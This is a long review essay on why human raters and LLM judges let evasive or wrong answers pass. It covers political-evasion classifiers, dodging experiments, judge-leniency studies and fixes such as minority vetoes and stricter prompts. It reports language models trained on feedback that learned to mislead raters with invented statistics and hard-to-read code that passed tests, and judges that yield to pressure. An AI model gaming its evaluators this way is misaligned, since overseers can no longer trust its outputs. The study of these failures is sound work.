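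The system may label replies as answers because they sound confident and as hedging because they are brief, but the evidence for this is thin. Syed and Pedersen chose three examples of each kind of error and inferred the causes by reading them. The 1980 reply is as confident as the one about regular order, so confidence can't be the whole explanation. A proper test would change the tone and keep the content the same, such as by comparing "eleven, I think" with "absolutely eleven".

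Splitting the questions may also have caused some errors. In another of their examples, the question is "So he said those things under oath?" and the reply begins "One-hundred percent" before denying several things. That opening makes little sense as an answer to this question, and may have answered another one that the journalist asked at the same time.

On the 237 exchanges in the final evaluation, the system gave the "clear reply" label to 68 of the 85 clear replies and 20 of the 117 ambivalent ones. If that label counts as accepting the reply, the system accepted 80% of clear replies and 17% of ambivalent ones. On an earlier set of 308 exchanges, the figures were 67% and 28%.

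On both sets, the gap between the two rates is above the 0.3 that made answering worthwhile in the earlier model. However, the presidents weren't tailoring their answers to this system. If confident phrasing does mislead it, a speaker who knew that could get many more evasions accepted.

The system never labelled a clear non-reply as a clear reply, but it labelled 12 of the 35 clear non-replies as ambivalent. One of them, from 1992, began "I'm not going to go into that". A judge that penalised ambivalence would have treated this open refusal as an evasion.

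### Prompting larger models

*CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim, 2026) describes an entry that used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model as judges. The system gave each model the label definitions and 27 labelled examples, then took a majority vote. If all three disagreed, it chose "ambivalent". It scored 0.80 in the final evaluation.

Turk and colleagues also tested their system on the same 308 exchanges that Syed and Pedersen used. Their published scores for each label imply that it accepted 58 of the 79 clear replies (73%) and 27 of the 206 ambivalent ones (13%). It was less than half as likely as the smaller system to accept an ambivalent reply, and somewhat more likely to accept a clear one. Turk and colleagues used these exchanges to choose their prompts and models, so the comparison slightly favors their system. Most of its errors still came from confusing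 clear and ambivalent replies.

GPT-5's score on these exchanges rose from 0.64 to 0.72 when Turk and colleagues added descriptions of the nine finer labels to its instructions, although it still had to choose among only three. They attribute the gain to the extra detail. Another likely reason is that the original instructions wrongly listed ignoring the question as a clear non-reply. The annotators' scheme calls this dodging and treats it as ambivalent, so GPT-5 was partly applying a different standard from the annotators. A developer who finds that an LLM judge disagrees with human raters should first check whether both have the same definitions.

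The models' average score also rose by nearly five points when they saw everything the interviewer had asked, not just the part under examination. A short reply may make sense only alongside the rest of the question, and a fluent reply may address a different part of it.

Asking for the finer label first also helped teams other than TeleAI. It makes a judge identify what is wrong with a reply, such as missing detail or a change of subject, before giving a verdict. The team that came joint second instead had its system recheck replies, but only when the system was less than fully confident. It checked replies it had labelled clear for signs of ambiguity, and replies it had labelled ambivalent for signs of directness. Checking in both directions matters because rechecking only accepted replies could make the judge harsher on real answers as well as evasions.

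### Romanian presidents

The US interviews are all in English and follow the conventions of one country's politics. Ștefan and Nisioi (2026), in *PolERo*, applied the same labels to 3,574 replies by five Romanian presidents between 2001 and 2026. They discarded questions with several parts because they didn't trust an AI model to split them.

Their annotators agreed more often than the American project's, with a kappa of 0.84 for the clarity labels, but found some of the finer labels very hard to separate. Kappa was only 0.26 for distinguishing dodging from deflection. Both leave the question unanswered, but they differ in whether the speaker acknowledges the question first.

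One president, asked whether forests were a matter of national security, called them a matter of "national spirit" and expressed confidence that things would improve. The annotators labelled this a deflection, but it could also be a polite no, since the president replaced the journalist's description with another. A Speaker ruling on the answer would have to decide how much to infer from the substitution.

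Ștefan and Nisioi's averages don't support their claim that indirect replies, such as general answers and deflections, tend to be "substantially longer" than direct ones. The claim is in line with earlier research on politicians who avoid questions by giving long answers. But in their data, clear replies averaged 88 words, ambivalent ones 67 and clear non-replies 40. The longest kinds of indirect reply (general answers, deflections and partial answers) averaged between 87 and 90 words, about the same as clear replies. Dodges averaged only 28 words, and half of them had 13 or fewer.

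In these interviews, the length of a reply is a poor guide to whether a president is evading. A judge that distrusted long replies would reject many full explanations and accept short evasive ones. A judge that treated length as a sign of effort would catch many evasions but would also mark down open refusals, because clear non-replies averaged less than half as many words as clear replies.

The Romanian presidents gave clear replies 55% of the time, compared with about 30% in the US data. Part of the difference comes from the split questions, because among US questions that had only one part, 36% got clear replies. The remaining difference could reflect the presidents, the journalists or the annotators.

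The share of clear replies also affects any judge trained on the labels. When Ștefan and Nisioi trained a model on the Romanian replies and tested it on the American ones, it accepted 54% of the ambivalent replies as clear. Most replies in the Romanian interviews were clear, so the model was too lenient on the American interviews, where most were not. A judge trained on a capable AI system's outputs might be lenient towards a weaker system for the same reason.

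Prompted models can err the other way, by labeling too many replies evasive. Ștefan and Nisioi found that Llama-3.3-70B, when given an example of each finer label, labeled nearly 80% of the American replies as deflections, so it would have seemed an excellent judge if measured only by how many evasions it caught.

### Where the labels are disputed

Some of the systems' "errors" are disagreements with human verdicts that a reasonable person could reject. The journalist in 2006 literally asked whether the president had a specific target. The reply, "Enough for the Government to succeed", gives a condition but no number, which comes close to saying no. Syed and Pedersen read the question as a request for a number, which makes the reply far too vague. Both readings are defensible, and the system may have taken the more generous one.

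Thomas and colleagues accept this. They describe the labels as "structured human judgments", say that disagreement may reflect real ambiguity, and warn against using a system's verdicts on their own as evidence about a politician. They also scored the competition generously, counting a prediction as correct if it matched any annotator's label. This is fair to a system that picks a defensible reading, but it hides differences in leniency in the cases where they are most likely to appear. If one annotator calls a reply clear and another calls it ambivalent, a lenient judge and a strict one are both marked correct.

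Scoring against the majority label, as Ștefan and Nisioi did for the clarity labels, reveals such differences, but it treats a two-to-one vote as the truth. Their annotators split that way on 13% of the replies in the test set. Reporting an LLM judge's results separately for unanimous and disputed replies would be more informative. A judge that accepts evasions all the annotators rejected is too lenient. If it usually matches the more generous annotator on disputed replies, the developer has to decide how much an answer should leave the listener to infer before calling the judge too lenient.

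## Human listeners and raters who miss a dodged question

The annotators who labelled presidents' answers were looking for evasions and had each question in front of them. People who listen to a politician or rate AI outputs often have neither advantage, and by the end of a fluent reply they may have forgotten the question.

### Listeners who forgot the question

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) tested this with a mock political debate. One speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care, but the question before it varied. Some listeners heard a question about health care, and others heard one about illegal drug use, which a separate group had rated as fairly similar to health care. In one experiment, some heard a question about the War on Terror, which that group had rated as much less similar. Afterwards, listeners picked the topic of the question from a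 list of four. The table gives the share who picked correctly.

| Experiment | Listeners | Health care question | Drug question | Terrorism question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (video) | 333 | 85% | 45% | – |
| 2 (audio) | 243 | 82% | 54% | 70% |
| 3 (video) | 275 | 84% | 67% | – |
| 4 (video) | 139 | 85% | 39% | – |
| 4 (video, question on screen) | 149 | 95% | 88% | – |

In the first experiment, Rogers and Norton also varied the instructions. Among listeners who heard the drug question, 39% of those given no particular instruction recalled it, compared with 25% of those told to consider whether they liked the speakers and 69% of those told to check whether the speakers answered. Rogers and Norton attribute this to people automatically judging whether they like and trust someone new, which leaves less attention for the answer. The 39% and 25% figures did not differ significantly, as one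 would expect if listeners with no instruction were already judging the speakers socially.

The second experiment measured how a dodge affected listeners' opinions of the speaker. Listeners rated his honesty, ability, likeability and trustworthiness, and Rogers and Norton averaged these ratings on a six-point scale. He scored 3.46 when he answered the question and 3.28 when he dodged a question about drugs, which is not a significant difference. He scored only 2.75 when he dodged a question about terrorism. In the third experiment, he scored 2.78 when he answered the health care question with pauses and "um"s, and 3.24 when he dodged the drug question fluently.

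Recalling the question is not quite the same as noticing a dodge, though. A listener who forgets a question about health care can work it out from an answer about health care, so the 85% figure overstates how many remembered. The mistake people made in the first experiment is better evidence. Of those who heard the drug question, 40% said it had been about health care, so they presumably saw no mismatch with the answer.

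The on-screen question may also have worked less well than the jump from 39% to 88% suggests. The jump shows that people read the question, but they may not have compared it with the answer. Similarly, the listeners told to check the answers knew they would have to recall the questions, so some may simply have memorised them.

In the second experiment, listeners who remembered the terrorism question rated the speaker much lower than those who didn't, but remembering the drug question made almost no difference to his rating. Some listeners who remembered the drug question may not have noticed the dodge, or may have noticed it and not minded.

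These dodges were also cruder than most replies that Speakers allow. Answering a question about drugs by talking about health care changes the subject, although a generous Speaker might treat addiction as a health matter. The minister who praises ambulance crews stays on the subject of ambulances. That kind of dodge is probably harder to notice, but Rogers and Norton did not test it.

### When dodging costs trust

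In later experiments described in *Politicians* (Fradera, 2017), David Clementson filmed an actor playing a politician who either answered a reporter's questions, changed the topic on one of them or gave a terse "no comment". Both ways of avoiding the question lowered trust in the politician, among 200 students and among 200 older Americans. Rogers and Norton's speaker also lost favour when he ignored the terrorism question, so the two sets of results are compatible if Clementson's changes of topic were fairly obvious.

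The penalty for "no comment" matters more to a judge who wants honest refusals, because politicians have good reason to dodge if listeners punish an open refusal but miss a fluent dodge.

Clementson also found that party supporters, Republican or Democrat, noticed changes of topic more often than people with no party. Strong Republicans were less likely to notice a refusal. Distrust may also make people listen harder and so help them notice a dodge. Clementson thinks distrust and noticing a dodge influence each other.

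Politicians do accuse each other of dodging. According to Scientific American, Clementson counted 51 such accusations in US presidential debates from 1996 to 2012. The accused candidate had at least mentioned the topic in every case and had gone off topic in a third of them, so Clementson concluded that most accusations were unfair. That conclusion holds only under a standard like Margaret Wilson's in New Zealand, under which a reply on the subject is adequate. Some candidates who stayed on topic may still not have answered the question.

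People taking part in a conversation can also fail to notice when it goes wrong. In one experiment in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, researchers crossed people's conversations with other people's, and only 10 of 15 participants identified that this had happened. With so few participants, the true rate could be anywhere from 38% to 88%.

### Raters under time limits

People who rate AI outputs face a similar problem, made harder because checking takes time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged two small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training on human ratings, usually through a reward model. Both models had about seven billion parameters and are long out of date, so the study is now mainly useful for what it found about the raters.

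In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, so few raters could have read one in full in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and paid more for correct verdicts.

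They trained the reading model twice, once with a general reward model based on people's preferences between chatbot responses and once with a reward model built for the task. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot, raters had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
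|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed while approval rose. The raters' true negative rate, the share of bad outputs they rejected, fell from 70% to 52% in programming and from 53% to 30% in the reading task with the task-specific reward model, where random guessing would have rejected about 50%.

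Lack of effort doesn't explain why the raters got worse. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. Most individual raters got worse, so a few gullible people don't explain the result either.

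The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of made-up statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied on their tests, and some incorrect programs passed them all.

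Most of these failures concern accuracy, since the reading model always chose an answer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to evasion. After similar training, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a 48% increase. In one set of tests, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The minister's reply about ambulances would count as empty rhetoric, and perhaps as paltering.

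### The dispute over the training setup

Some later work accepted Wen and colleagues' result without questioning it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) called it a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of what a flawed reward can do, and reported that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the setup where approval rose by 9.4.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the reading setup was far from ordinary training. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't determine whether an argument was true. The model being trained received only the start of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to find the answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model almost always gave the same answer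 letter regardless of the question, but its reward still rose.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. In a further run, they kept the new model but cut the passages again. Accuracy hardly rose, so missing information probably explains most of the failure to learn. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward increased, so missing information probably doesn't explain all of the original pattern. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human ratings.

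Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that truncating texts is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to check long documents. Such supervision is worth studying, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither the truncation nor the withheld passage, so readers could not tell how unusual it was.

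The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, at least for the reading task. It weakens the findings about the raters much less. However the trained models' wrong answers became persuasive, raters who had the whole passage and three minutes to judge still accepted about two-thirds of them.

The programming result also holds up better. The code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which might have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products that learned from users' ratings.

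### Missing an evasion and letting it pass

A judge can accept an evasion because they missed it, or because they noticed it and decided to tolerate it. Suppose a judge notices an evasion with probability n and accepts an evasion they have noticed with probability t. The chance that the judge accepts an evasion is then

p_e = (1 − n) + n × t.

In an invented example, a hurried rater notices 30% of evasions and tolerates 20% of those (n = 0.3, t = 0.2), while a Speaker notices 95% and tolerates 75% of those (n = 0.95, t = 0.75). Both accept nearly the same share of evasions, but different remedies work for each.

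| Judge | Evasions accepted now | If the judge noticed every evasion | If the judge tolerated none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried rater | 76% | 20% | 70% |
| Lenient Speaker | 76% | 75% | 5% |

Helping raters notice a dodged question would remove most of the problem, while telling them to be strict would do little. With the Speaker, an order to be strict would remove most of the problem, and help with noticing would do little.

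A lenient Speaker usually notices a dodged question, because the ruling often follows a point of order in which a member has just said what is missing from the reply. Gerry Brownlee said that it was not for him to judge whether a minister's answer was satisfactory. He left open the possibility that the answer was unsatisfactory but declined to act on it. Putting the question on a screen in the chamber might help the public, but it wouldn't change his ruling.

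Raters can tolerate evasions too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen a response that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus, then praised the other response, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, as "specific and accurate".

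Some of these people probably did notice. Wu found signs of awareness in 40% of participants, and nine of them described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards although they hadn't objected to any swap earlier. They may have doubted their memory or thought complaining wasn't worth the trouble. As Wu points out, the training data is equally wrong whether a rater missed the swap or kept quiet about it. But the remedies differ, because a clearer page won't help someone who noticed the swap and needs an easy way to report it.

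Wu found a similar contrast in LLM judges. A model that can detect a mistake may still go along with it. Nine of the fifteen models tested almost always corrected a calm but false statement about which response they had chosen, but when explicitly pressured to change a choice, the typical model did so about 91% of the time.

Comparing two outputs can also force raters to accept an evasive answer. If both responses avoid the question, the rater still has to choose one, and the data include only that preference. Letting raters mark that neither response answered the question would record the evasion as well.

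### Helping raters notice

*The Artful Dodger* displayed the question on screen, which suggests that a rating page should keep the request visible next to the output. This matters most for long tasks, where the request may be many pages above the agent's final report. The page should show the exact request, because a summary can hide the evasion. Rogers and Norton warn that television captions are often as vague as "the economy", which may help a speaker who answers a different question on that theme. Similarly, an agent's report about better logging would look more responsive on a page headed "payment code" than on one headed "stop the double charge and confirm that the fix works".

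Asking raters to quote their evidence also seems to help. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) paid online workers to judge whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search. When workers only had to give a rating, a single worker agreed with the reference labels 65% of the time. When they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported the rating, agreement was 80%, even though the researchers ignored the pasted text when scoring the ratings. That was nearly as good as a majority vote of five workers who gave only ratings (84%). Experienced workers took 29 seconds when they had to paste in text, compared with 27 seconds for a rating alone.

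The extra step may have made people look for evidence before deciding. It may also have put off careless workers, since Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some people might have avoided the task because it looked slower.

The method would need adapting, because relevance to a search is closer to being on topic than to answering a question. A rater could easily paste the minister's sentence about record funding and think it supported a pass. The instruction would have to ask for the words that give the number of ambulances or say that the number is unavailable, and let the rater reply that the answer contains no such words. Kutlu and colleagues similarly had workers type a fixed phrase when nothing on the page supported their rating, which happened in about 10% of cases.

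Developers can also give raters an AI assistant, but what it shows them matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model. On the 280 sentences an AI fact-checker was least confident about, raters were right 69.3% of the time unaided and 73.3% with the AI's search results and selected quotations. This evidence improved their accuracy when the AI had reached the correct verdict and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong.

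Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored 84–86% when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, they did not do significantly better than unaided raters. An assistant that helps raters judge evasions should therefore probably highlight the passages that come closest to answering the question and leave the verdict to the rater.

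Assistance that helps raters at first may stop helping later. In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped significantly on the difficult sentences, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were unaided.

More time would presumably help in the reading task, since the people who set the correct answers had no time limit, but none of these studies compared short and long limits. The programmers used more than nine of their ten minutes and still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs, so raters also need to know what to check. Even with transcripts, McGowan's readers often disagreed about whether a parliamentary answer was full or partial.

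### Writing the instructions

The qualities listed on a rating form may also affect what raters notice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's ratings of identical content spanned the entire scale, and suggests that their idea of quality may depend on what stands out to them at the moment. If a form lists clarity, tone and detail, the ambulance minister could score highly on all three. The first item should be whether the output gives what was requested, so that raters judge this before forming an impression of its style.

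Long instructions may not solve the problem. Kutlu and colleagues first tried detailed definitions and examples of each level of relevance, but workers found them frustrating and became less sure how to classify pages. Each new batch also produced cases that the instructions didn't cover. The researchers eventually used short instructions and a four-point scale in everyday language, with no neutral option. They noticed that Google's much longer guide for its own search raters told people to "use your judgment" 22 times.

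Instructions for judges who tolerate evasions have to say what to do after noticing one. A form could ask separately whether the reply gave the requested information and whether the rater would accept it. A rater who answers "no" and then "yes" has noticed the evasion and tolerated it, perhaps because the question was unreasonable or a partial answer was good enough. The developer can then decide whether that is a good reason, and change the rule if it isn't. A rater who wrongly says that the minister gave the number of ambulances needs help noticing that the answer is missing.

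## How lenient LLM judges are and what makes them stricter

An LLM judge can accept most of the bad outputs it sees, even though it avoids some of the problems that make human raters miss a dodged question. It doesn't get tired, and it can refer back to the question as it reads.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this using feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. (This is not the Jain team that studied AI help for fact-checkers.) Fourteen language models wrote comments to help the students fix their code, and then all 14 judged whether each comment was valid. The judges could see the assignment, the student's code, a corrected version and the test results. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, so the researchers could check the judges' verdicts on those comments.

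Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. These rates are close to those of the lenient judge in the earlier payoff model. Evasion was worthwhile under that judge because the gap between its two acceptance rates was below 0.3.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%. The gap between its acceptance rates for valid and invalid comments is about 0.37, so at the same stakes answering would still be worthwhile despite the valid comments it rejects.

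The comparison with evasions is loose, because the invalid comments were mistakes. About four-fifths of them made a wrong suggestion, and the rest referred to code that the student hadn't written. A comment that only explained what the code does, without helping to fix it, counted as valid. The experts found 145 such comments among nearly 6,000, so the study provides little evidence about how an LLM judge treats a reply that is true but unhelpful.

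### Accuracy figures that hide leniency

A lenient judge can look accurate if most of the outputs it sees are good. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of good outputs and rejects 25% of bad ones. If 80% of the outputs are good, the judge agrees with the truth this often:

0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 81.8%.

A judge that accepted everything would agree 80% of the time. Out of every 100 outputs, the first judge accepts about 77 good ones and 15 bad ones, so 16% of what it accepts is bad. The table gives the same calculation for other mixtures of good and bad outputs.

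| Outputs that are good | Judge agrees with the truth | Accepting everything agrees | Accepted outputs that are bad | Rejected outputs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 90.7% | 92.5% | 6% | 66% |
| 80% | 81.8% | 80% | 16% | 39% |
| 50% | 60.5% | 50% | 44% | 14% |
| 20% | 39.2% | 20% | 76% | 4% |

The first row has roughly the mixture that Jain and colleagues found in their labelled comments. With so few bad outputs, the judge is less accurate than one that accepts everything, as it is whenever more than about 86% of the outputs are good. Two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes. A developer who looked only at the rejected outputs would probably decide the judge was too harsh and loosen it, which would make the real problem worse.

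The lower rows matter to anyone who tests a judge on a strong system and then uses it on a weak one. The same judge's accuracy drops from 91% in the first row to 39% in the last, where it accepts 79% of the outputs although only 20% are good.

### Giving a minority a veto

Jain and colleagues found that a simple majority vote among their 14 models rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments, no better than a typical judge alone. A majority vote corrects a judge's mistakes only if most of the other judges don't make the same ones.

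They therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The veto accepted 95.5% of the valid comments and 69.1% of the invalid ones. The gap between these rates was wider than before, but still only about 26 percentage points.

Lowering the number of rejections needed to veto a comment wouldn't solve the problem, because the judges often miss the same invalid comments. If each judge independently caught a quarter of the invalid comments, all 14 would miss a given one only about 2% of the time, but all 14 missed about 26% of them. Those comments would pass even if any single judge could reject a comment. That rule would also reject many valid comments, since only 58% of them were accepted by every judge, though missing verdicts may account for part of the shortfall.

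Missing verdicts also made the majority vote less accurate. In about 10% of cases, the judge failed to return a usable verdict, often because it garbled the comment it was judging. The majority rule needed eight votes to accept a comment, so a missing vote had the same effect as a vote to reject. At worst, the rule's estimate of how much of a model's feedback was valid was off by 14.8 percentage points. Recovering most of the missing verdicts reduced the worst error to 4.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the veto. Counting unusable verdicts separately would help developers avoid mistaking missing votes for strictness.

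### Correcting the pass rate

The second remedy corrects the overall score and leaves the verdicts unchanged. Jain and colleagues start from the formula that Lee and colleagues used for the same purpose. With 14 models writing comments and 14 judging them, there are 196 acceptance rates and 42 unknowns: the share of valid comments from each model, and a true positive rate and a true negative rate for each judge. They then use regression to estimate the values that best reproduce the acceptance rates.

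A high acceptance rate can mean either that the comments are good or that the judge is lenient. So the researchers penalised any solution that departed from the human labels, most heavily when it got the true negative rates wrong. Without labels, the regression's worst error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's comments made the regression about as accurate as the veto, and labels for five models' comments reduced the worst error to 1.2 points.

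The last figure makes the regression look slightly better than it is. Only six models had labels, so calibrating on five left only one for testing. The 1.2 points is the average error over six such tests, whereas the veto's 2.8 points is the worst error among all six models.

The correction also can't show which outputs are bad. A software company might use it to estimate that 80% of an agent's reports are sound when the judge passed 92%. But the shop owner from the earlier example has only one report, about a checkout page, and still doesn't know whether customers will be charged twice.

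The formula also assumes that a judge's rates stay the same from one system to the next. Suppose a judge with the rates in the table accepts 91.8% of a new system's outputs. The formula then puts the share of good outputs at 80%. But if the new system makes subtler mistakes, and the judge rejects only 15% of the bad outputs instead of 25%, the true share is 62%. Wen and colleagues saw a similar change in human raters, who caught fewer of a model's mistakes after training had made its arguments more convincing. Outputs written to fool the judge could lower that rejection rate further. The safest calibration would therefore include some human labels for the new system's own outputs, although developers hoped to avoid that work by using the judge.

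### Sixty ways to set up a judge

A cheaper option is to change the judge's instructions or use a different model. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested both on 600 difficult exam questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered. Each judge received the question, Gemini's answer and the correct answer, and decided whether Gemini was right. The study tested 60 judge designs by combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort.

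The designs were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. They probably did so much better than the judges of student feedback because they had the correct answer to compare with and most of the models were newer. But the accuracy figures depend partly on the judges' verdicts. If at least 90% of the designs agreed on a question, the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth, and they settled only the other 47 questions by hand. A mistake that nearly every judge made would therefore count as correct. The 14 judges of student feedback shared many mistakes of that kind, though they had no answer key.

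Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances. This is different from how often a judge accepts bad outputs, since a judge whose only error is accepting one wrong answer has a leniency of 100%.

Leniency fell as the prompt became more detailed, from 81.3% with a basic instruction to 73.3% with a short prompt that included four examples and 52.4% with a long one that included detailed principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts. Multiplying the number of errors among them by the leniency percentage gives the number of lenient errors, and the remaining errors were too strict.

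| Prompt | Leniency | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 81.3% | 330 | 76 | 406 |
| Short | 73.3% | 283 | 103 | 386 |
| Long | 52.4% | 249 | 226 | 475 |

The long prompt prevented about 80 wrong acceptances but caused 150 more wrong rejections. Most of the fall in leniency came from those added rejections. If wrong rejections had stayed at 76, the drop in wrong acceptances would have lowered leniency only to about 77%. The short prompt led to the fewest errors overall.

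Whether the long prompt is worth using depends on the outputs being judged. On the 47 questions where the designs disagreed most, the long prompt raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.3%. But about five in six of its extra wrong rejections were on 124 easier questions, where at least 90% but not all of the designs gave the same verdict. Two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, made more than half of the long prompt's wrong rejections on those easier questions. The long prompt would therefore seem much more harmful to a developer who tried it on one of these two models than to one who tried it on GPT-5.5 or Kimi K3.

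### Rewriting the rule for an LLM judge

The long prompt asked the judges to be careful and also gave them stricter rules. One critical error made the whole answer false, even if the final result looked plausible. The reasoning had to be sound, and a multi-part answer failed if any part was wrong or missing. An answer that reached the right result by bad reasoning might therefore pass under the basic prompt and fail under the long one. Since the researchers used one set of true verdicts for all three prompts, some of the "wrong" rejections may have been correct applications of the stricter rules.

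This resembles rewriting a standing order. Australian Speakers decided that an answer relating to one part of a question was "directly relevant", so a minister could ignore the rest, but the long prompt required every part to be correct. An LLM judge that followed that prompt would fail the minister who was asked how many ambulances were out of service and when the government knew, and replied only that "my department briefs me every morning".

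Rewording a rule is more likely to work on an LLM judge than on a Speaker. Australia's House of Representatives added one word to its rule and left the interpretation to Speakers, who read it generously. A developer can write the rule and the precedents together, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff did with their 14 examples. Unlike a Speaker, an LLM judge doesn't work among colleagues who prefer the old practice. Nine of the ten models were less lenient, by the researchers' measure, with the long prompt than with the basic one.

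The size of the change varied greatly between models, though, much as New Zealand's Speakers applied one standing order in very different ways. The leniency of gpt-oss 120b fell from 64% to 14%, while that of Gemini 3.7 Flash fell only from 97.4% to 96.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only one of the ten to become more lenient, by about one point. Switching models changed leniency by 23 points on average, compared with 18 for switching prompts. More reasoning effort made almost no difference.

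Averaged over all the prompts, leniency ranged from 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On the 124 easier questions, it ranged from 0% to 100%, but some of those extremes are based on very few errors. GPT-5.5 scored 0% because all five of its mistakes on those questions were wrong rejections. It was right more than 99% of the time, so that score doesn't make it a harsh judge.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend using simple prompts and averaging the results of two or three different cheaper models. They tested averaging on a separate task, rating how positive or how toxic a sentence was, and found that groups of three different models had 35–37% less bias than single judges. Some models rated too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled out. Averaging would help much less with models like those that judged the student feedback, most of which were too lenient.

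One can only find out how lenient an LLM judge is by comparing its verdicts with human ones. Few researchers seem to do this. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a recent analysis of research on generated text, in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly checked it against human judgement.

### One model in two legal tests

A model that is lenient on one task may be strict on another. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, acted as the judge in two studies of legal writing and was too lenient in one and too strict in the other.

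In *Beyond Case Law*, the legal study described earlier, GPT-4o was a stricter judge than the human raters. Members of the public had asked South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety rules, and GPT-4o compared AI-written answers to their questions with the agency's official replies. The human raters were two of the study's authors, who agreed well with each other but weren't specialists in fire law.

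It is unclear who was right about one of the answers that only GPT-4o rejected. Someone had asked whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could go without fire detectors. The agency replied that the ramp might qualify for an exemption because outside air flows through it, and advised the person to consult the local fire station. The AI-written answer listed eight kinds of exempt place, including bathrooms and certain factories. One item covered places open to the outside air, but the answer left the person to work out that this was the relevant one. The human raters accepted the answer because the list was correct and useful, but a judge looking for a responsive answer could reasonably reject it.

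The other study used the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. After the real candidates had finished the 2025 exam, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave its case to three language models and had each write a judgment under the same time limit. The official examiners marked the judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o then marked them using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

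| Paper written by | Examiners' total | GPT-4o's total | Examiners' mark for legal provisions (out of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o would have comfortably passed all three papers, but the examiners failed them. GPT-4o and the examiners mostly agreed about language and style but disagreed about substance, most of all about whether the papers applied the right law. Claude's paper cited articles that don't exist, yet GPT-4o gave it 28 out of 30 for its use of legal provisions.

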